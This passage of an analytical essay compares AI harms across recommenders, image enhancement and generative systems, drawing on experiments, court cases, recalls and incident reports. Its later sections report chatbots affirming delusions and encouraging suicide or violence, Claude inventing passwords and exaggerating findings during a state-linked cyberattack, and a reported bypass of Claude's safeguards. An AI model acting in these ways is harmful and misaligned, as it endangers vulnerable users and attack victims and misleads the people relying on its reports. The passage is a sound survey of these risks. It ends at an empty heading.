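More verdicts might have helped show how much harm can be traced to recommendation systems. Judges chose test cases from more than 6,000 lawsuits so that both sides could learn what juries think, but more of the test cases have settled than have reached trial, Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* The most recent test trial, involving two teenagers, ended on 2 November when Snap became the last of four companies to settle. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences on causation, because it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a particular feature harmed her. He thinks they are settling even cases they might win because they fear a huge verdict.

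### Experiments that change the feed

Courts have to imagine one person's life without the feed, whereas an experiment can compare large groups of people randomly assigned different feeds.

Meta and academics collaborated on the largest experiments, which took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some of the more than 20,000 participants on each platform from the usual feed to one with the newest posts first. These people spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. After three months, their political attitudes and feelings towards the other party had not changed detectably.

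*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports another experiment from the same project, which cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight measures of attitudes changed noticeably, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. Removing reshared posts didn't change opinions either. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

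Two experiments that researchers ran on X without the company's help did find effects. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in Science, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or hostility to the other party. After three days without changes, a browser extension spent a week moving these posts down for some participants and adding extra ones for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

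Participants then rated their feelings towards supporters of the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare these differences with about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. Participants who saw more hostile posts also felt angrier and sadder while using X, but the researchers no longer found this effect when they asked after the experiment. Rearranging the feed had no significant effect on how much people used X.

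The researchers designed this rearrangement themselves, so it is evidence of what ranking can do, but not of what platforms' own algorithms do. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence of the latter. They compared the feeds that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users in 2023 with the newest posts from accounts those users followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed.

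In summer 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty, hostility to the other party and wellbeing did not change. Switching the algorithm off for people already using it did not change their political attitudes.

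The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. New users of the algorithmic feed began following conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing in a chronological feed. A move to the right, like one to the left, isn't an injury, but it matters that a private company's choice of weights and rules can change what people believe without their knowing it.

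### Why the experiments disagree

Duration explains less of the difference in results than one might expect, because the shortest experiment found an effect on hostility and the longest found none. What the researchers changed probably matters more. A chronological feed changes nearly everything users see, so it can reduce incivility while increasing untrustworthy content, and these effects may cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues altered only the posts they expected to cause hostility.

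It also matters whether an experiment turns the algorithm on or off. The Meta experiments turned it off for people who had used it for years. If it had already influenced whom they followed, removing it for three months would not undo that, and Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern on X. But the people whose opinions changed in their experiment were from the roughly one in four users who had chosen the chronological feed. These users may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, and may react to the algorithm differently.

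The studies also measured different outcomes on different platforms. Opinions about a news story change more easily than loyalty to a party, and X is more political than Facebook and had a different owner with different aims. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Meta had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the 2020 election. The feed used as the baseline in the Meta experiments therefore contained less misinformation than usual, which could have made the algorithm look less harmful than it normally is.

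None of these experiments involved children or measured self-harm or eating disorders, the subject of the lawsuits. In a 2018 experiment, people who stopped using Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier, but they also gave up their friends' posts, the advertisements and the habit of checking their phones, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of ranking.

### Why these harms are hard to count

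A recommender might do a lot of harm without producing one provable case. Suppose that 10% of a million teenagers would become depressed anyway, and that a feed raises this to 10.5%. The feed has caused 5,000 cases of depression, but there are now 105,000 depressed teenagers and no doctor can tell which of them the feed affected. For any one of them, the chance that the feed caused the depression is about 5%, which is too low for a court that asks what probably caused an injury. An experiment would need about 58,000 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. These numbers are invented, and the true effect might be zero or much larger, but almost every method that has found harm from other systems would miss an effect of this size.

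Incident databases rarely record such gradual harm, and when they do record harm involving a feed, they tend to classify it by its most visible problem. The AI Incident Database, for example, records Facebook's role in Myanmar mainly as a failure to moderate hate speech.

It is also unclear what a feed should be compared with. Every feed needs some order, and the newest-first order in the Meta experiments showed people more untrustworthy content. Blaming the recommender for everything harmful in a feed would overstate its harm, because people would have seen some of that content anyway and sought out some of it themselves. Counting only the harms that ranking can be proved to have caused would leave almost no cases.

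Harm is easier to trace when a system recommends accounts instead of posts. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal, working with academic researchers, set up test accounts on Instagram and viewed a single account in a network that traded in child sexual abuse material. Instagram immediately suggested others in the network. The researchers could see the recommendations and knew what had triggered them, so they didn't have to estimate an effect on anyone's mood.

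### Does recommendation count against the claim?

The evidence on recommendation systems counts against the strong claim, though less heavily than wrongful arrests and the Dutch benefits scandal do. A row of suggested films and the feed that Molly Russell saw are the same type of output, so output type alone cannot determine how dangerous a system is. This argument holds regardless of how much harm feeds do overall, provided that ranking contributed to serious harm at least once. The coroner's finding, the leaked documents on Myanmar and the Instagram tests make that hard to deny.

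Output type seems to predict the kind of harm, because a ranking mostly hurts people through repeated exposure, whereas a false match or a false debt hurts them through one decision. It is not known whether recommenders are less likely than generative systems to cause serious harm, or whether the harm they cause is milder. The experiments on adults found small effects, but even a small effect could matter a great deal across billions of users.

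## Are enhancement systems safer because they only improve existing material?

A recommendation system only changes the order of posts, but an enhancement system alters the material itself. A poor input lacks the detail that people want from the better version, so the system has to add detail that the input doesn't contain. The risk can be easy to miss because the result usually looks much like the input. A sharpened photo shows the same street, and a cleaned-up recording contains the same conversation.

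### Why lost detail cannot simply be recovered

Engineers describe the problem with an equation:

y = Ax + noise

Here x is the original scene, y is the available photo or scan, and A is the process that turned x into y, such as blurring, shrinking or skipping some of the measurements. Enhancement means working back from y to x. If A discarded detail, many different originals fit the same y, and mathematicians call the problem ill-posed.

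Suppose a camera replaces each block of four pixels with a single pixel that holds their average, and that this pixel has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). All three of these blocks would produce it:

| Original block | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bright upper half | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
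| Bright left half | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 100 |

About 8.75 million combinations of four whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 have an average of 100. Knowing exactly how the camera works doesn't help to choose between them. Shrinking the enhanced image again as a check doesn't help either, because every combination shrinks back to 100.

An ordinary resizing program fills the block with a fixed formula based on the recorded pixels. An AI system fills it with whatever usually appeared in similar places in its training images. If most of those places had a bright upper half, it will draw one here. The guess is often right, which is why the results can be impressive, but the edge it draws comes from other pictures.

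Making the result sharper can also make it less accurate. Suppose the original is equally likely to be bright on top or on the left. Averaging the two gives a blurry block (200, 100, 100, 0), whose squared error is 100² + 100² = 20,000 in either case. A system that picks one of the two sharp blocks at random has no error half the time and an error of 80,000 the other half, so its average error is 40,000, twice as much. Resch, in *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, describes a 2024 study that proved a similar general result, that perfectly realistic restorations carry at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the problem.

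Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) show in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* that a system can add a false detail only if that detail would be almost invisible in the measurements. They also prove that any system whose answers fit the measurements and vary little between runs will add some small false details. Better engineering can therefore reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

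A machine can make this kind of error without AI. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox office scanners were changing numbers in documents. Their software saved space by storing one copy of a small patch of the page and reusing it wherever a similar patch occurred, so a 6 could turn into an 8. On one building plan, three rooms of different sizes all came out as 14.13 square metres. The wrong digits were sharp, so their appearance gave readers no reason to doubt them.

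### Invented and missing structures in medical scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds a picture from a long series of measurements. According to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday et al., 2026), a complete series would take several hours. Hospitals therefore take only some of the measurements and use software to reconstruct the image. Deep learning makes brain scans four to ten times faster. Shorter scans let hospitals see more patients and give each patient less time to move and blur the image.

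Antun, Renna and colleagues gave the first widely known warning in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019, published in a journal in 2020). They tested six neural networks for MRI and computed tomography (CT). In one test, a program searched for the tiny change to an image that would most disturb the reconstruction. Changes that people could barely see produced false features in several networks' reconstructions, and some of these features would have been hard for a doctor to dismiss as errors.

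In another test, the researchers added playing-card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images. A network trained only on pictures of ellipses failed to reproduce any of them. Another network reproduced them well, even though its training images had contained nothing similar. However, it was among the networks most easily disturbed by tiny changes. The tiny changes that disturbed the networks did not affect an older method without deep learning, which the researchers used as a check.

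The search for tiny changes looked for the worst case, so it does not show how often ordinary scanner noise or patient movement would have the same effect. Antun and colleagues acknowledged that such errors might be rare and that only large statistical tests could settle the question. Later research has added more realistic examples. Buğday et al. reproduce a brain scan in which the software added a groove that the patient did not have, and a knee scan in which it removed the signs of a torn meniscus. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) shows a brain scan, accelerated threefold, in which a network erased a groove.

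Iagaru and colleagues cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product for speeding up MRI. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it matched or beat the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, meaning features that come from the imaging process instead of the patient. In two patients, new artefacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease, and only the other images from the same examination showed that there were no lesions. Artefacts can be harmless, so the 84.8% is not a rate of invented diseases. But the study does show that doctors can rate an image as better overall while it contains new errors.

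The usual quality scores miss such errors too. The most common one, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), depends on the average squared error over the whole image:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(maximum brightness² ÷ average squared error)

Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, calculated how much PSNR would change if software erased a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres, about the size of a cube with sides just under 5 mm. It would fall by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% rise in the average squared error. A reconstruction can therefore be very close to the original on average and still omit the stroke a doctor is looking for.

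Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found that only 18 recorded both a quality score and a radiologist's assessment of the same data. Hallucination was mentioned in 39% of the studies of generative methods, the highest share among the four largest families of methods, but only 11.3% of those studies included a radiologist assessment. These figures are minimums, because the reviewers relied largely on titles and abstracts. The review also does not estimate how often hospital software erases a lesion. The evidence on scans so far shows that serious errors can happen and that most studies would not detect them, but not how many patients they have harmed.

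### Pictures of the wrong person

Errors in faces are easier for the public to see. In 2020, researchers at Duke University released PULSE, a program that takes a tiny picture of a face and searches for a realistic face that matches it when shrunk. Users gave it a pixelated photo of Barack Obama and got a white man. The result was correct by the program's own standard because the new face matched the pixelated photo when shrunk.

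On 11 September 2025, the day after the activist Charlie Kirk was shot in Utah, the FBI published two blurry photos of a person of interest. Peters (2025) reports in *Internet detectives are misusing AI to find Charlie Kirk's alleged shooter* that many people replied almost immediately with "enhanced" versions. A Utah sheriff's office then posted one on Facebook as a "much clearer image of the suspect", according to Fox 13's *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*.

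DW's *AI image of Kirk shooter fuels conspiracy* (2025) compared the AI-enhanced picture with the original. The AI had added a watch, put a meaningless symbol on the cap, distorted the flag on the shirt and smoothed the face. After police arrested a suspect, people noticed that his mouth, chin and nose did not match the picture and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man. The main harm was confusion, and no one is known to have gone to jail because of the picture. If officers had run a face search on it, the software would have looked for people who resembled the altered face.

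In January 2026 a masked immigration agent in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good. NPR (2026) reports that users of X asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" him, and that a picture of an apparently unmasked agent then circulated widely. PolitiFact describes the picture as showing a completely different person. The camera had not recorded the face under the mask, so even a perfect system could only have guessed at it. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that enhanced faces may be clear but "devoid of reality" when used for identification.

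After Alex Pretti was killed in another Minneapolis shooting that month, people shared an AI-enhanced frame from a genuine video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* reports that one officer's hand appeared where another officer's head should have been. An attentive viewer can spot an error like that, but has no such warning when the enhancement produces a plausible but wrong face.

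Police have made similar mistakes. In September 2026 a sheriff in North Carolina withdrew an AI-altered image his office had posted to identify people connected to a break-in, and ended the practice (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance suspect photos*). The same week, police in Auckland posted a photo of a recovered bass guitar. They said it was a Fender worth NZ$4,299, but the one in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand.

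News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), based on reporting by the broadcaster RNZ, reports that a staff member used AI because the original photo was blurry. The police confirmed this and said it broke their rules. The error caused only embarrassment, but the software that added a false brand name could as easily change a digit on a number plate.

### Enhanced video in court

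The leading American decision on AI-enhanced evidence is Washington v. Puloka, a triple-murder case. A bystander had recorded about ten seconds of blurry iPhone video of the shooting. The defence hired a videographer, who enhanced it with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and other editing software. Prosecutors objected, and the court held a hearing on whether the jury could see the enhanced video.

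According to Resch, the defense's videographer had no forensic training, did not know what videos the program had learned from, and could not explain how it worked. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the program had multiplied the number of pixels by about 16. At least 15 of every 16 pixels in the enhanced video therefore had no direct counterpart in the recording. He also said that the program had removed information that was in the original.

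Standard resizing methods also add pixels, but forensic analysts accept them because they calculate each new pixel from the recorded ones with a published formula, so another analyst can repeat the calculation and get the same result. Nobody could check the output of Topaz Video AI in this way.

In March 2024 the judge excluded the enhanced video. Washington courts ask whether the relevant experts generally accept a new scientific technique, and the judge decided that those experts were forensic analysts, not film-makers. He also found that the video used "opaque methods" to show what the model "thinks" should be there, and that its small value as evidence did not justify the risk of misleading the jury. The jury saw the original footage and convicted the defendant, who received a life sentence.

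One trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but Resch found no published American ruling, as of December 2025, that had approved generative enhancement of video as trial evidence. Either side can benefit from invented detail. In this case the court excluded enhanced video that the defendant wanted to use, and the same reasoning would protect a defendant from a prosecutor's enhanced video.

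### Surgical navigation

The most serious alleged injuries in this area come from surgery. TruDi, a navigation system, shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, announced that the system now used machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points. TruDi is a borderline case because identifying anatomy is recognition, but the surgeon gets a guide to the patient's own body with computed information added, which is closer to enhancement than to a verdict.

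Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) examined US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records. The system had been on the market for about three years before the change, and in that time the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of the reported injuries, the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside patients' heads.

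Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, have sued in Texas. Each had a stroke after damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries supplying the brain, during operations in 2022 and 2023. Fernihough's lawsuit claims that Acclarent set a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the allegations. Acclarent denies them and says it only distributed the system. Acclarent's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence linking the AI to any injury.

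The rise from 8 reports to at least 100, roughly nine times as many a year, does not show that AI made the system more dangerous. Nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change, and surgeons may have used TruDi much more often later. The FDA sometimes receives several reports about one event, and its reports are not meant to establish causes. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, performed both operations in the lawsuits, so it is hard to separate the system's effects from the surgeon's. Court records may eventually show whether the display was wrong and, if so, whether the machine-learning feature was responsible.

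### Recalls of medical devices that use AI

Recalls are a firmer record than injury reports because a company or regulator has acknowledged a fault. Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall database in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for other devices that the FDA cleared by the same route, which does not require tests on patients.

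That comparison may exaggerate the difference because many AI devices have not been on the market long enough for a late recall, which raises the share of recalls that come early.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices it covered.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
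|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

The difference in recall risk between software alone and software with hardware remained after adjustment for other device features. Hardware can overheat, break or lose its connection, so some of these recalls probably have little to do with AI. The benefit of clinical studies was less certain after the adjustment. Devices with missing information about studies had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

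Neither study separated devices that improve an image from devices that find a tumour in it, so their recall figures cannot show whether enhancement is safer than recognition. The figures do undermine the assumption that software cleared by a regulator has been tested on patients.

### Can engineers limit the error?

Developers have a good reply to some of these criticisms. In MRI they know A precisely, because it follows from the physics of the scanner and the choice of measurements. They can require the image to agree with everything the scanner measured, so the software can make up only what the scanner did not measure.

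Iagaru and colleagues calculate how wide the gaps are by taking a collection of realistic images and finding how far apart two of them can be while fitting the same measurements. If a system's images are realistic and agree with the measurements, it cannot add a false detail larger than this distance. In the four-pixel example, suppose only the two half-bright blocks are realistic. The distance between them is √(200² + 200²), or about 283, and no single answer can guarantee an error below half of that, about 141. A hospital could use such a calculation to decide how much it can safely speed up a scan when looking for lesions of a given size.

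But the calculation is only as good as the collection of realistic images. Mai and colleagues found that no named dataset used in the field covers acute stroke or bleeding in the brain. If a collection contains no strokes, the resulting limit can't be used to judge whether the software could erase one. The method also requires knowing A, and nobody knows exactly how movement, bad light and compression degraded a security camera frame.

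Uncertainty maps are another common safeguard. The software reconstructs the same image many times and highlights the places where the results differ. This works if the results cover all the realistic possibilities. Otherwise, Iagaru and colleagues warn, the map can present an invented feature as certain. For instance, a system trained only on blocks with a bright upper half might draw a bright upper half in all 100 attempts, and the map would show complete agreement even if the original block was bright on the left.

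Hospitals can also compare reconstructions with other evidence, as doctors did with the false features in the temporal lobes. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests reconstructing several types of scan together so that a feature is less likely to appear in only one of them. It also notes that older methods can smooth away fine structures, so returning to them could still mean missing something small. A fair comparison must include the scans patients would otherwise have had, some of them blurred because the patient could not lie still.

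### When enhancement is low risk

Upscaling an old film for television viewers is among the safest uses of AI, because nobody makes a decision based on the result if the software gets a background passer-by's face wrong. A tool like Topaz Video AI can be suitable for this and unsuitable for a murder trial, even though it does the same thing in both cases. The EU's exemption for standard editing depends on how much a tool changes the material, not on how people use the result, yet changing a few pixels can be enough to alter a number plate or hide a small stroke on a scan.

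The danger is greatest when people rely on a detail that the camera or scanner did not record and have no way to check it. If noise removal garbles a word on a phone call, the listener can ask the speaker to repeat it. A detective watching an enhanced recording of a robbery can go back to the original footage, but only if somebody kept it and told him that the version he saw was enhanced.

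## What harms come from generative systems and not from the others?

Generative systems can produce a convincing record of something that never happened, such as a fake video call, which leaves no original to check it against. An enhancement system starts from a real photo or scan. This difference is the best reason to treat generative systems as a separate and more dangerous class. Some of the harm they have done could hardly have come from systems that only label, score, rank or sharpen pictures.

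### What an open set of outputs adds

A spam filter has two possible outputs, while a program that writes 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰. Nearly all of those texts are gibberish, but the rest include almost anything a person could write in 100 words. A user's request steers the program towards the ones they want.

A system that can produce any voice or face can imitate a particular person's. Generative systems can also fake a court judgment or a text message from an ex-boyfriend. A chatbot can keep up a conversation for months and fit each reply to what the user has written. Generated instructions or computer code can directly help someone who is planning a crime.

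Forgers, actors and programmers could already do all this, so generative AI often matters because it is cheaper. Suppose one phone call in 1,000 brings a swindler $5,000. If he pays people $10 per call, each success costs him $10,000 and he loses money. If software makes the calls for 10 cents each, a success costs $100 and he keeps $4,900. The fraud is then profitable even if the software is no more convincing than a person.

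### Cloned voices and fake video calls

In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering and design firm, joined a video call with what seemed to be the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Police said the fraudsters had imitated everyone else on the call using video and audio they found on YouTube, as Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports. The employee had been suspicious at first, but according to Fortune (2024) he made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million.

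Most victims lose far less than Arup did. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report for 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints mentioned AI (about 2%), and they accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in losses (about 4%). The average loss was about $40,000 in the AI-related complaints and $21,000 overall. Arup's loss was about 640 times the AI-related average.

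The higher average doesn't show that AI makes a given fraud more costly. Investment scams, which cause large losses with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The FBI warns that its AI figures may be too low, and victims do not always realise that a voice or picture was fake. The figures could also be too high if they include swindlers who merely advertised an "AI" trading scheme.

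AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the total. It mentions calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in distress.

Cloned voices are also useful for purposes other than theft. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) covers 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023. In some, anonymous callers used synthetic voices to send police to schools, hospitals or private homes over invented emergencies, a crime known as swatting. The people in those homes had no contact with the software, and it did not imitate them.

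### Grok and sexualised images

The largest documented episode of AI-generated sexual images involved Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built into X. From December 2025, any user could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that an abuser previously had to get a suitable tool, upload a photo, generate the fake in private and post it somewhere else. A single public reply to Grok replaced all four steps.

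Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days starting then. To estimate how many were sexualised, Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand.

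The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, counted 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000 images (a figure reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*) and scaled this up to about 3 million. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the group AI Forensics, used a Google model to describe another 20,000 images from a slightly earlier period.

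| Estimate | Dates of images | Share | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 53% | Anyone in minimal clothing, such as underwear or a bikini |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% | Sexualised images of women |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 65% | Men, women or children in sexual positions, revealing clothing or sexual fluids |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 3% | Users who asked for a sexualised image of a real person and got it |

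TechSpot gives a higher figure, 85%, from the researcher Genevieve Oh. Booth mentions an estimate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which is close to the New York Times figure of 1.8 million images in nine days, or about 8,300 an hour.

None of the January estimates measured consent, so all of them would count a bikini picture that a woman requested of herself. Such requests were probably a minority. Bouchaud found that when people called on Grok in a reply, 97.5% were replying to somebody else's post, although this figure includes people who only asked a question.

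The number of sexualised images of children is less certain. CCDH found 101 in its sample and estimated a total of more than 23,000. Chance variation in the sample alone could put the total between about 19,000 and 28,000. Bouchaud checked by hand the images of people who looked 18 or younger and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That figure is an extrapolation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), whose definition of sexualized images includes people in swimwear. Nobody has published a count of the illegal ones. On 15 January, 29% of the images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

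X limited image generation to paying users on 8 January and a week later said it had blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. Fontana and colleagues collected their data after that. They had 50,041 conversations in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. A model flagged 2,643 of these, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the total. Their test was much stricter than the earlier ones, so the fall to 3% exaggerates the improvement.

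Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases. About 81% of the people in the images looked feminine. Many requests were for small changes, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent, which a filter for words like "naked" would miss.

Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after the restrictions, even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom, the British regulator, was still gathering evidence in October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Vergnolle writes that the European Commission's case was still open in December, when an EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect.

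In one respect, this episode is hard to sort by output type. Grok returned an altered copy of a photo, as a photo enhancer does. It belongs with generative systems because it fabricated the body in the picture, but someone classifying the tool before its release might well have called it a photo editor.

### Invented citations and false records

Legal citations follow a strict pattern of names, volume, page and year, so a language model can easily produce one that looks real for a case that does not exist. In Mata v. Avianca, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

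Atherton's roundup of entries added to the AI Incident Database between February and April 2026 has similar examples. An American appeals court sanctioned lawyers in a case involving apparently fake citations, and a draft of South Africa's national AI policy reportedly cited works that do not exist. In England, West Midlands Police reportedly relied on false information from Microsoft's Copilot when dealing with a ban on visiting football fans.

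Li and colleagues coded most court cases of this kind as two failures, because the model invented something and the lawyer did not check it. Anyone with a legal database can look up a case, and the usual damage is a fine and some wasted time. Deliberate forgeries can do more harm. Atherton lists the case of a Florida woman who reportedly went to jail in 2024 after an ex-boyfriend gave the authorities a fake screenshot of text messages, allegedly made with AI, as evidence that she had broken her bail conditions. The harm to her was much the same as the harm to people whom police arrested after a false face match.

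### Suicide and violence after long conversations

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. If a user writes that his mother is spying on him, the chatbot bases its later replies partly on that claim. Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

The number of replies adds to the risk. If one reply in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads 20 replies a day for 50 days has a 63% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). In practice, a dangerous reply also stays in the conversation, where it may make others more likely.

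Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, a site for conversations with invented characters. His mother sued, alleging that the chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. Character.AI and Google, which had business ties to it, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

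The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide in April 2025 and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denies responsibility and says the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both statements about the conversations could be true. In another lawsuit, the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's paranoid beliefs about her before he killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025.

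Atherton's roundup includes more deaths of this kind, such as those of a Colorado man whose suicidal thoughts ChatGPT allegedly romanticised and a Florida man whose delusions Google's Gemini reportedly reinforced. These are allegations or press reports, not findings. The roundup also includes a different kind of case, in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn Canadian police about violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia, although its system had flagged them. If so, the system labelled the chats correctly and the company did too little in response.

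Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with an AI companion on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. He pleaded guilty in an English court and was sentenced to nine years in 2023. The judge referred to psychiatric evidence that his loneliness and depression had made him vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement.

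Chatbot cases are easier to examine than those involving feeds, because the transcript records every word the system wrote to one person. It still cannot show what that person would have done without the chatbot.

### Cyberattacks and the worst cases

The most serious worry about generated code and instructions is that they could let a few people do damage that once required a large, skilled team. The evidence for this includes tests and at least one real campaign.

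On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no deliberately planted weaknesses. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Some of the test conditions favoured the attacker, because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test did not measure how likely anyone is to use the models this way against a real company.

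In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and that people made only a few important decisions in each attack. It also reported that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its findings, which slowed the attackers down. Outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to check its account.

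Atherton lists another case as a real event. Someone reportedly got around Claude's safeguards and used it to help steal data from the Mexican government. In both campaigns, the system wrote code for a person to run and also acted on other people's computers.

The fear that AI will help someone build a biological weapon is based mostly on tests and precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training, though it had not established that the model would.

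### Does output type predict the kind of harm?

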